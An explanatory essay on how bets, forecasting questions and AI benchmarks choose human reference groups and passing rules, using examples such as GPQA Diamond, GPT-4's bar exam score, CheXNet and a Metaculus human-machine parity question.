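# Above-average human standards in bets, forecasts and benchmarks about AI

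## What it means to compare a machine with a human

Anyone who says that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached human level is comparing its performance on some task with that of particular people. Bettors, forecasters and the designers of benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) have to choose those people. Many choose people well above average, such as graduates, working professionals or champions, and this choice can determine whether the system passes.

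On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, OpenAI's model o1 beat one group of experts and lost to another. It answered 77.3% of the questions correctly, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has gathered human scores on AI benchmarks, lists three human results for the same questions. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 21.9%, experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%, and the experts in the original GPQA study scored 81.2%. OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to beat its recruited experts, but cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. A year later, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) still used the lower expert figure, giving the baseline as 70%.

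Human scores on GPQA also depend on which set of questions is used. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts got 65% of the full set's 448 questions right, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34%. The Diamond subset favours questions that expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. That filter raises the expert score and lowers the non-expert score to 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the 21.9% is not a measure of how much chemistry a physicist knows. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page prints the 65% and 34% beside its Diamond scores, although both belong to the full set. This mix-up could have decided a bet in 2024, but it matters little now because the top model on that page, GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%, above every human figure here.

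### Baselines, bars and resolution criteria

The *human baseline* is the measured human result on a task, and GPQA Diamond appears to have several. The *reference group* is the people whose performance defines the baseline. The *bar* is the level of performance a machine must reach for a bet, question or benchmark to count as passed. A *passing rule* turns the group's results into a bar, for example by taking the median or the second-best score out of ten. Because somebody has to choose the bar, two people who accept the same measurements can set different ones.

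A *percentile* is the share of a reference group that a given performance exceeds, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing the group. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) shows this with the score of 298 out of 400 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers. The score is near the 90th percentile of people who took the exam in February, most of whom were retaking it after failing in July. It is at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed, though the last two figures are estimates that assume a normal distribution of scores. On the essay half of the exam, GPT-4 is at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

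A bet or forecasting question also has *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide how it is settled. These specify in advance what has to happen, by what date, and which source will count as proof. When the date arrives, a judge or the site's staff consult that source and apply the criteria as written, even if this goes against the question's intent. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved "no".

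Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to make the title match the resolution conditions, and its *Question checklist* asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria do. A headline about "human-level" mathematics would fail that check if the criteria named only one test and one score. The market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* is narrower, and it names a benchmark, a source for the score and a rule for results that fall exactly on a boundary. But it admits only AI systems without "unfair advantages over human baseliners", so even a question about a raw score depends partly on a comparison with people.

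### The ladder of reference groups

Researchers tend to report human scores for a few loosely defined groups of people, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has ranked. It used a statistical method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, and entered each group as though it were a model. A higher number means greater estimated capability. The example scores come from different tests, so the scores in that column cannot be compared with each other.

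| Reference group | Who they are | Example of a score | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 34.5% on MMLU, a broad academic exam | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people working outside their field | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | People trained or employed in the field of the task | 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond | 2.54 |
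| Committee of domain experts | Several experts with their answers pooled | 35% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 2.97 |
| Top performer | Exceptional individuals | 90% on MATH, by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 4.53 |

By the Lab's estimate AI had passed the first three rungs by 2025, on technical and scientific tests only.

A committee's score can be calculated in more than one way. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The 35% human score for FrontierMath is a combined score, the share of problems that at least one team solved, so no single team had to reach it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, above the average team but below the combined score. Other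 committees are scored by majority vote. In *CheXpert* (2019), a study of chest X-rays, an AI model did better on three conditions than each of three radiologists but worse than their majority vote. On that evidence, the result of a bet that AI would beat "doctors" would depend on whether the word meant individual doctors or a majority vote.

The ladder is rough, because most rungs are based on two to four scores and their order depends on which tests are included. The Lab left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. When those were included, the average human ranked above the domain expert, largely because average people had taken the puzzles while the experts had taken the science exams. One reader also objected to the names of the rungs, since average humans, generalists and experts all remain employable. The Lab answered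 that a score at expert level means matching experts' accuracy on closed test questions, not being able to replace them at work. That seems right, but a bet that says only "expert level" leaves out this distinction.

### Mean, median and typical practitioner

After choosing which group of humans to compare a machine with, one must still choose a score to represent that group. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images. It used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are right) and recall (the share of pneumonia cases that the reader catches). The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442. Their median is 0.374, but the highest score raises their mean to 0.387. A machine scoring 0.385 would therefore have beaten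 three of the four radiologists and still been below the mean.

CheXNet scored 0.435, which clears the mean and the median and just misses the best reader.

The typical practitioner, the person who would otherwise do the job, may be different again. All four radiologists were academics at one university, with between 4 and 28 years of experience. They saw only frontal images and had no patient history, which a doctor at work would normally have. There was also no independent answer key. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader, human or machine, against the labels the others had given, so a radiologist who was the only one to spot a real pneumonia would have scored lower for it. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) attributes the low scores of both the radiologists and the machine to how ambiguous the disease looks on an X-ray.

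With only four radiologists, even CheXNet's win over their average is uncertain. Rajpurkar and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but their test did not account for the chance that four other radiologists would have done better or worse. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) redid the comparison with a method that does, using the area under the curve, which measures how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones. CheXNet scored 0.77 and the radiologists 0.73, but the radiologists' 95% confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.83, includes CheXNet's score.

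Better reporting could prevent some of these problems. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, asks developers to state whether their human group was average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks for the experts' fields, and for a reason if human performance is summarized with a statistic other than the mean or the one used for the model.

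### Two attempts to fix the ladder

Google DeepMind has twice tried to replace these loose clusters with definitions, both times to specify what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines levels of performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") at least the 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, but the paper doesn't list the tasks or give the exact share a system must pass.

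Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill the task requires. For English writing, the reference group is people literate and fluent in English. Somebody must therefore decide who belongs in the group for each task. Morris and colleagues depart from this standard when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, since most people are not skilled at drawing.

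In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues instead use one fixed group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. They want a wide sample to capture the range of human ability. They add the schooling condition because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually develop fully in adulthood and hone through formal education. In the United States, the condition would exclude about 9% of adults aged 25 and over, based on the 2022 census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). Google's public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, omits the condition from its three-step summary and refers only to adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult", which is a higher but vaguer standard.

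Under the 2026 proposal, people and machines take the same tests under the same conditions, across ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The resulting profile shows where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample on every faculty, but decided against it because it is hard to put an error margin on a maximum. That standard would also tend to rise with sample size, since a larger sample is likely to include a better top performer.

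The same percentile means very different things in the two schemes. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist, so a machine could read X-rays better than 99% of a representative sample and still be worse than every radiologist. At the 99th percentile of *skilled* adults, it would be better than nearly all radiologists. This matters less in tests of broad faculties such as memory, which everyone has, but anyone who uses "99th percentile" in a bet still needs to specify the comparison group.

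### What "superhuman" leaves open

The strongest chess programs are superhuman under any choice of reference group or passing rule. They have ratings around 3,700 on the Elo scale, against a little over 2,800 for the best human players. Under the Elo formula, the human would be expected to score less than 1% of the points in a match, though the comparison is loose because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other. Earlier programs are harder to classify. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Morris and colleagues class it one level below the modern program Stockfish, which they rate superhuman.

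Whether CheXNet outperformed humans depends on which humans it is compared with. It beat nearly everybody if the group is all humans, because few people can read a chest X-ray. Among the four radiologists, it came second. Rajpurkar and colleagues described it as "exceeding practicing radiologists", which is true if the standard is the radiologists' average, but the best of them still scored higher.

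Some tests can barely show superhuman performance if the standard is a group of experts. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a chemist's blog post, objects to calling any GPQA Diamond score over 69.7% superhuman. It assumes that OpenAI's experts each answered questions in biology, chemistry and physics. An expert who got everything right in their own third of the test would then need only about 55% on the rest to average 69.7%. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who answered what, so the 55% is a guess. The post also argues, independently of that figure, that a biologist, a chemist and a physicist working together should get close to 100%, because the answer key consists of what experts agree on. A model that scores 96.3% has outscored the individual experts but has almost no room to outscore such a group. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists "expert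 human superiority" as one ingredient of the old recipe for benchmarks, and GPQA as a test that is now saturated.

Comparisons between machines and humans depend on cost and effort as well as strength. OpenAI entered a model built from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the same conditions as the human contestants: ten hours, six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. Money and time also affect the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want response speed measured alongside accuracy, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours.

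They also favour testing a model together with its *harness*, the software around it that supplies instructions, memory and tools. Their reasons are that developers often keep the inner workings of their systems private, and that people use the whole system anyway. They concede that the same model then looks more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

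## Reasons for a bar above the average, and the case against one

The simplest reason for a high bar is that a machine can beat the average adult at a skilled task, such as reading chest X-rays, without being good at it. Other reasons concern what tests leave out, when AI becomes dangerous, how much harm rare mistakes can do, and how to avoid disputes over a bet. The main objection is that most people would fail a test with such a high bar, even though they are intelligent.

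### The person who does the job now

A machine that takes over a job replaces the people who do it now. They are usually better at it than a random adult, because they trained for it and because employers turned away some of those who were bad at it. A test of whether a machine can take over a job should therefore compare the machine with people in that job.

This argument supports a bar above the average adult, but a lower one than bettors often choose. Half of all radiologists are worse than the median radiologist and are still employed. A hospital needs the machine only to be as good, for its price, as the weakest radiologist it would still employ. The machine doesn't have to match a champion or the 99th percentile of the profession. It doesn't have to be an expert in everything either, since radiologists aren't also experts in unrelated fields such as tax law.

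The machine may also do work that no professional was doing. In the comments under Alyssa Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, one reader points out that cheap robotaxis would partly replace drunk or tired drivers, who are worse than taxi drivers. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight may have had no doctor to ask, in which case the fair comparison is with a web search.

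### A margin for what tests miss

Models have done better on tests than at work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by those who expect it late. One possible cause is that companies train models for the tests. Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the gains on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that companies spend on having PhDs, doctors and other experts write questions and example answers aimed at the abilities that the benchmarks test.

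One response is to require a machine to beat experts by a wide margin before treating it as their equal. This works only if a higher score makes up for what the test leaves out, and one of Patel's stories suggests that it often doesn't. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn it. Patel thought the reply missed what makes human workers valuable. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a separate training process for every such small task. A person can learn the task from experience and a few corrections. Raising the required accuracy from 90% to 99% would not test for that ability.

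GPQA Diamond has the same limitation. The top model leads the best group of experts by 15 points, a wider margin than most bettors would have thought to require in 2024, but many biologists who would score far lower still have jobs.

Slow adoption could also explain why models look better on tests than at work. If firms take years to adopt new tools, the tests may have measured the models accurately, and no margin was needed. Patel rejects this explanation, arguing that firms hire capable newcomers all the time and that a model that can read a company's files in minutes should be easier to bring in than a person. The reply is good for office work, but weaker for work where the law requires a human to sign off. Nearly a year later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive. A bettor who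 shares this worry would do better to change the test than to raise the bar, for example by comparing a model with an ordinary new hire over a month in a real lab.

### Effects that begin at expert level

Expert baselines are easiest to justify in tests for dangerous knowledge. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes many of the feared scenarios as ones in which AI acts as a "capability multiplier", letting an inexperienced person do dangerous work that previously required a highly trained expert. To replace the expert, the model would need roughly the expert's knowledge, so the experts' score is often the most informative comparison. Experts are also a more stable baseline than other models. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one, every step can look small even as the absolute level of skill becomes alarming.

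A beginner might get useful help from a model that falls short of an expert. A sample passage in STREAM, with invented numbers, allows for this by using a novice baseline. Science undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer declares in advance that a lower score from the model would be strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has that skill, and would call for more tests. With only an expert bar, a model that scored between the students and the experts would fail and get no further tests.

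Research is the other case where people expect large effects at expert level. According to STREAM, OpenAI and Anthropic both class a system that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. But research can speed up before then. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the independent AI evaluator METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

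Later evidence supports METR's objection. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR spent three months embedded in Anthropic and found the company making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before. METR judged that heavy use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. By Anthropic's figures, its model Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development in August. Patel still thought that AI as good as the best human researchers was between a couple of months and a couple of years away, so a forecaster waiting for AI to reach that level would have missed the doubling in speed.

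### Rare mistakes

A benchmark usually reports the share of answers that a model gets right, but in many jobs a rare disaster matters more than that share. In 2022, Vance used rough estimates to argue that people are extraordinarily good at avoiding disasters. About one cosmetic operation in 300,000 on healthy patients ends in death. If a typical operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to kill the patient, surgeons make a fatal mistake about once in 60 million chances. Vance also guesses that about ten McDonald's employees a year shout racial slurs at a customer. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, so this happens about once for every 2.5 billion customers served. For car drivers, Vance estimates one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The best comparable figure the essay gives for a neural network is about one failure in 33,000.

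These numbers make people look better than they are. Vance concedes that they are rough, and they depend heavily on how many chances for error one assumes. If each operation counts as one chance, the surgeon's rate falls to one in 300,000. One reader objected that the comparison sets human catastrophes against a neural network's ordinary errors. A driver's mistake, such as misreading the road, isn't counted if the driver slows down and recovers, but the neural network's figure includes every bad output, however harmless.

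Other readers attributed much of workers' reliability to the system around them. Better tools, training and procedures have made surgery far less deadly, for example, and institutions catch many of the mistakes people still make. Jobs have also developed around the mistakes people tend to make, so a machine that made fewer but stranger ones might still do worse. One reader replied that if machines can't use the same training and procedures, people are still more reliable and should keep the work. That is a fair answer for an employer, but it has no bearing on whether people or machines are more intelligent.

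Vance's argument supports a demanding bar, but not necessarily one above the average. By these estimates, the average surgeon is so reliable that even matching the average would be hard. The measure should change from the share of correct answers to the rate of serious failures.

Measuring a very low failure rate takes many trials. MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, has 10,000 images. A model that got them all right could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 60 million would take about 180 million trials without a failure. Most bets require far less testing. When the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten difficult tasks, one reader complained that the terms didn't require success to be repeatable, so a single lucky success might count.

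### Avoiding disputes when a bet is settled

Because measured scores are uncertain, a bar well above the experts' average makes a bet easier to settle. On GPQA Diamond, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way, if one treats the 198 questions as a random sample. The experts' score is uncertain too, since the two groups of experts got different results. If the bar had been 70%, the bettors would have been left arguing about whether the result was luck and which group's score to use. A model that passed a bar at 90% would have scored well above both groups.

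The higher bar still leaves room for dispute over near misses. A model that scores 89% may have fallen short by bad luck, just as one that scores 69% may have against a bar of 70%. Failing the higher bar is also weaker evidence of how a model compares with people, since a model at 85% would lose the bet despite outscoring both groups of experts.

A high bar can make disputes worse when the result depends on human judgement. The blogger Sean Goedecke observes that it's easy to tell when an AI is less smart than you, because you can see its mistakes. If it is smarter, you are the one making mistakes, and you have to rely on subtler clues. This is a serious problem in judging whether a novel deserves a prize, but not in chess, where the rules decide who won, or in mathematics when a computer can check the proof. A bettor who wants a high bar to avoid disputes should choose a task whose outcome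 anyone can check.

Setting a bar at any height is also no use until somebody names a test. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar about GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared the model with a long list of proposed tests and noted that none of them is generally accepted.

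### Tests that most people would fail

A definition of human-level intelligence is flawed if most humans don't meet it. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made an argument of this kind in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, concluding that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they consider three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues hold that models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human meets it.

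They also object to requiring mastery of every field, because no individual has it. Expecting one system to match a physicist at physics and a novelist at fiction means comparing it with a group of people. That standard is reasonable for forecasting how many professions AI could enter, but every human would fail it as a test of intelligence.

Even the median is too high a minimum for intelligence. If the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be higher, but always less than half. The proposal is useful for finding weak spots, but it would be a mistake to turn it into a pass mark for general intelligence.

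In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers discussed the comment, Tim Maudlin argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. We infer intelligence from a person's answers partly because we know a human brain produced them. A computer is built very differently, so the same inference may fail. If Maudlin is right, raising the bar won't help, because a bigger table could clear a higher bar too. Someone who accepts his argument needs evidence about how the system works.

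Daniel Story, another commenter, questions which tasks count. Chen and colleagues start from a definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Story objects that their own definition covers the ability to control a body. A high score on the remaining tasks wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about how broad the test should be. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects to the question itself and criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The term AGI is little help in choosing a bar, since researchers disagree about what it means, as *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes.

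### Moving the goalposts

A very high bar can be fair if both sides accept it before they see the result. Raising the bar because a machine has cleared it is a problem, since anyone who can do that every time can never lose the argument. According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, Chen and colleagues accuse critics of language models of retreating in this way after each success and predicting failure at the next step. They see this as stubborn doubt rather than a scientific theory. They add that ten years ago people would have considered a machine human-level AI if it could pass school exams and hold a decent conversation.

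Patel thinks some goalpost-moving is justified. In 2020, Patel would have felt certain that a model as capable as Gemini 3, Google's leading model in late 2025, would automate half of all knowledge work. When it didn't, Patel concluded that the earlier definition of AGI had been too narrow, and now takes AGI to mean something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Revising the definition is a normal way to learn from a failed prediction, since some abilities Patel had taken as signs that a machine could do most office work turned out to be poor indicators.

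Some people who dismiss a milestone after AI reaches it had already rejected it as a bar, so they haven't moved the goalposts. Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. AI systems have since reached that standard, and Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, concedes that the answer was right. Sanderson could keep rejecting the olympiad as a bar without changing his position, though Patel, who had suggested it, had to change his.

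Someone who revises a bar honestly admits that the machine cleared the old one and names a new one that it could also clear. Patel did the first, writing that models had in many ways surpassed the earlier definition. It is less clear whether Patel did the second. In 2025 Patel expected to say in 2030 that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z", and nobody can test a claim about unnamed abilities. But the 95% figure is testable in principle, and Patel has since changed position. By November 2026 Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

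Developers can also change the standard after a test. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer may want a higher bar, because a model that stays below it needs fewer safeguards. To guard against this, STREAM recommends that companies state before testing which results would raise a model's risk level. Bettors should also keep to the terms they set in advance. Someone who discovers halfway through a bet that the benchmark was a poor test still has to pay if they lose, but can choose a better test for the next bet.

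### Doing without the comparison

"The next Turing tests", an August 2026 article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors, questions the whole practice of measuring AI against people. It objects to treating progress as a single ladder that leads to human-level and then superhuman intelligence. CHIA, the Cambridge research centre where one of the seven writers works, summarizes the alternative in its announcement *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). Evaluators would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role (which the article calls diversity), whether working with the system empowers people or makes them dependent on it (partnership), and whether using it benefits society as a whole (systemicity).

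Hernández-Orallo has long held a version of this view, and recalls calling in 2000 for "non-anthropomorphic" tests of intelligence, meaning tests not modelled on humans (Hernández-Orallo, 2020). *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defends Alan Turing's original comparison, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. It argues that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of AI's goal and never thought of running it as an actual test. Practical contests began in the early 1990s. On this reading, a comparison with humans can help explain the field's goal even if it is a bad test.

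The *Science* proposal would be good advice for a hospital or school deciding whether to use an AI system. Bettors would find it harder to use, since no judge could say by a fixed date whether a system had benefited society. Evaluating partnership also requires a human baseline, because to find out whether AI improves a person's work, someone has to measure how well that person works without it.

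### Matching the bar to the question

Whoever sets a bar should first decide what a pass is supposed to show, then find the lowest level of performance that would show it. If a particular group of people performs at that level, they are the reference group. A margin should cover only measurement error. Abilities that the test doesn't measure need a separate test. All of these decisions have to be written down before the results come in.

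An ordinary person should be able to pass a test of general intelligence, because ordinary people are generally intelligent. The test should cover a wide range of tasks at a level that most adults reach, and allow for some weak spots, because people have them too. An olympiad gold medal can be evidence of general intelligence, but a system shouldn't be marked down for lacking one.

To judge whether a machine will replace a given worker, the comparison is with the least capable person the employer would still pay to do that job, after allowing for the difference in cost. The test has to cover the whole job, including rare serious mistakes and whatever a new employee would learn in the first few months. A workplace trial would be better evidence than an exam. A machine that fails the test may still put some people out of work, since an employer who can give it half the work may need fewer workers.

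An AI system can speed up research without matching any human researcher, so the useful comparison is between what researchers get done with the system and without it. METR's estimate for Anthropic comes close to this, but it compares the company with itself a year earlier, so METR has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. An expert bar becomes relevant when the question is whether research could continue at the same pace without human researchers. That bar is very high for a leading AI company, because the system would have to match some of the best people in the field.

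## Choosing the people and the passing rule

The common passing rules are a percentile, a credential or title, beating some number of recruited people, beating the best of them, a majority vote and a combined score. Some of these are more lenient than they sound, and the choice of people often affects how hard the test is to pass much more than the choice of rule does.

### Percentiles, credentials and titles

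A percentile is the most direct rule. It works well for the SAT, an American college admission test, because enough students take it for its publisher to report the score at each percentile. But most benchmarks have at most a few dozen human results. A 99th percentile estimated from thirty people is an extrapolation, because the best of thirty randomly chosen people is on average at about the 97th percentile.

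A credential, such as a PhD or a medical licence, is easy to check, but it only sets a minimum level of skill, and the people who hold it can be far above that. A bet that AI will match "a licensed lawyer" could mean matching the pass mark of the licensing exam, which is the level of the weakest new lawyer, or matching a typical new lawyer. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored above the pass mark but just below the typical new lawyer.

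Titles vary more in the kind of standard they set. Chess players become grandmasters by meeting fixed standards, so that title works like a credential, while only one person at a time can be world champion. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is closer to a percentile. About a twelfth of contestants get one, so a gold medallist has outscored roughly 92% of a field whose members were already selected by their countries.

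### Beating some of the people tested

When nobody knows the distribution of human scores, a bettor can recruit a few people and require the machine to beat some of them. Ten people drawn at random from a large group divide it into eleven slices: everyone better than all ten, everyone between the best and the second-best, and so on down. By symmetry, each slice holds one eleventh of the group on average. The second-best of the ten has nine slices below, so that person is on average at 9/11, or about the 82nd percentile. In general, the *k*th best of *n* random people is on average at percentile (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1).

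That is only an average. Nine times in ten, the second-best of ten random people will be somewhere between the 61st and the 96th percentile. With three people the range is wider, and the middle one can easily be anywhere from the 14th to the 86th percentile. Two bettors who word the standard identically and each recruit three people could therefore end up with very different bars.

For the best of *n* people, the formula gives *n*/(*n* + 1). The best of three is on average at the 75th percentile, the best of ten at the 91st and the best of a hundred at the 99th. A claim that an AI did better than the best human tested therefore means little unless the reader knows how many people took the test.

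The best score is also partly luck. Suppose ten people are equally able, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of three points, which is about right for a test as long as GPQA Diamond. The highest score will on average be between four and five points above their true level. Using the second-best result instead, as the video-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 does, reduces the gap to about three points.

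Using the best person as the standard also means choosing which of that person's results to count. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents learn unfamiliar games by playing them, lists a "Human Top-1" alongside the agents. In its dungeon game, each player has five scored attempts to find a good escape route. The top human reached the maximum score of 100 on the fifth attempt and averaged 67.8. Claude Opus 5, running in the Claude Code harness, also reached 100, typically on its second or third attempt, and averaged 94.1. Of the eight highest-scoring AI agents, only Claude Opus 5 matched the human's best score, but five had a higher average than the human.

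### Two out of three

Requiring an AI to beat two out of three experts is nearly the same as requiring it to beat the average expert, though it sounds stricter. An AI that outscores at least two of three people has outscored the middle one, and the middle one of three randomly chosen people is on average at the 50th percentile of the group they were drawn from.

The probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a machine beats a random member of the group with probability *p*. It beats all three with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so its chance of beating at least two is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

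| Chance of beating one random member | At least one of three | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

A machine at the group's median passes the two-of-three test half the time. A machine better than 80% of the group passes about nine times in ten, but beats all three people only about half the time.

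Recruiting more people makes a median test more reliable without making it harder. A machine that beats 60% of the group is above the median, but it has only a 65% chance of beating at least two of three people drawn at random from it. Its chance of beating a majority rises to 75% with eleven people and about 98% with 101.

These figures assume that the machine performs equally well every time. If its performance varies, it may do badly enough on one occasion to lose to all three people. If its results are distributed like those of another random member of the group, it and the three people are equally likely to finish in any order. It still beats at least two of them half the time, but it beats all three a quarter of the time instead of an eighth.

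The height of a two-of-three bar therefore depends almost entirely on who the three people are. Suppose an exam is so specialised that one group, such as physics graduate students, makes up the top 1% of adults at it. The next table shows where several rules put the bar on average, first with random adults and then with members of that group.

| Rule | Random adults: percentile of all adults | Top 1%: percentile of all adults |
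|---|---|---|
| Beat at least one of three | 25 | 99.25 |
| Beat at least two of three | 50 | 99.50 |
| Beat all three | 75 | 99.75 |
| Beat the second-best of ten | 82 | 99.82 |
| Beat the best of ten | 91 | 99.91 |

With the students, switching from the easiest rule to the hardest raises the bar by less than one percentile of the adult population. Under the two-of-three rule, replacing random adults with students raises it by almost fifty percentiles. The rule still matters to anyone who wants to rank the machine among physicists, but a bettor who wants a bar well above the average person can achieve most of that by choosing the group.

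### The parity question

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a forecasting question on Metaculus, uses a two-of-three rule. The machine takes an exam against three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, from universities in the top 25 of a recognised ranking. The question resolves "yes" if the machine outscores at least two of them before 2040.

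Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a prediction market with an earlier deadline, quotes the rest of the procedure. Three expert interviewers, who play no part in choosing the students, put the same questions to all four contestants over two hours. They are supposed to design the questions to favour the humans, and they can use text, images, speech or other electronic means. Everyone has full access to the internet, but nobody may consult another person, and the students can't use the machine they are competing against. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are.

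The rule itself requires only a median performance. It may in effect require less, because the three students come from different fields and answer the same questions. Suppose the exam covers the three fields equally, and each student gets 90% of the questions right in their own field and 45% in the other two. Each would score 60% overall. A machine that got 65% in every field would beat all three, even though each student was far better than the machine in their own field. The internet would help the students with unfamiliar subjects, but they couldn't learn much physics in two hours.

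The exam is hard for the machine because the interviewers choose questions to favour the humans. On ordinary science questions today's best models would probably win, as they do on GPQA Diamond. One Manifold trader commented that language models are already basically at expert level on at least some kinds of exam question. But the interviewers could instead use puzzles that depend on a diagram or a sound, and Manifold's version lets them invent new questions during the exam. The result depends on whether they can find enough questions that graduate students get right and the machine gets wrong.

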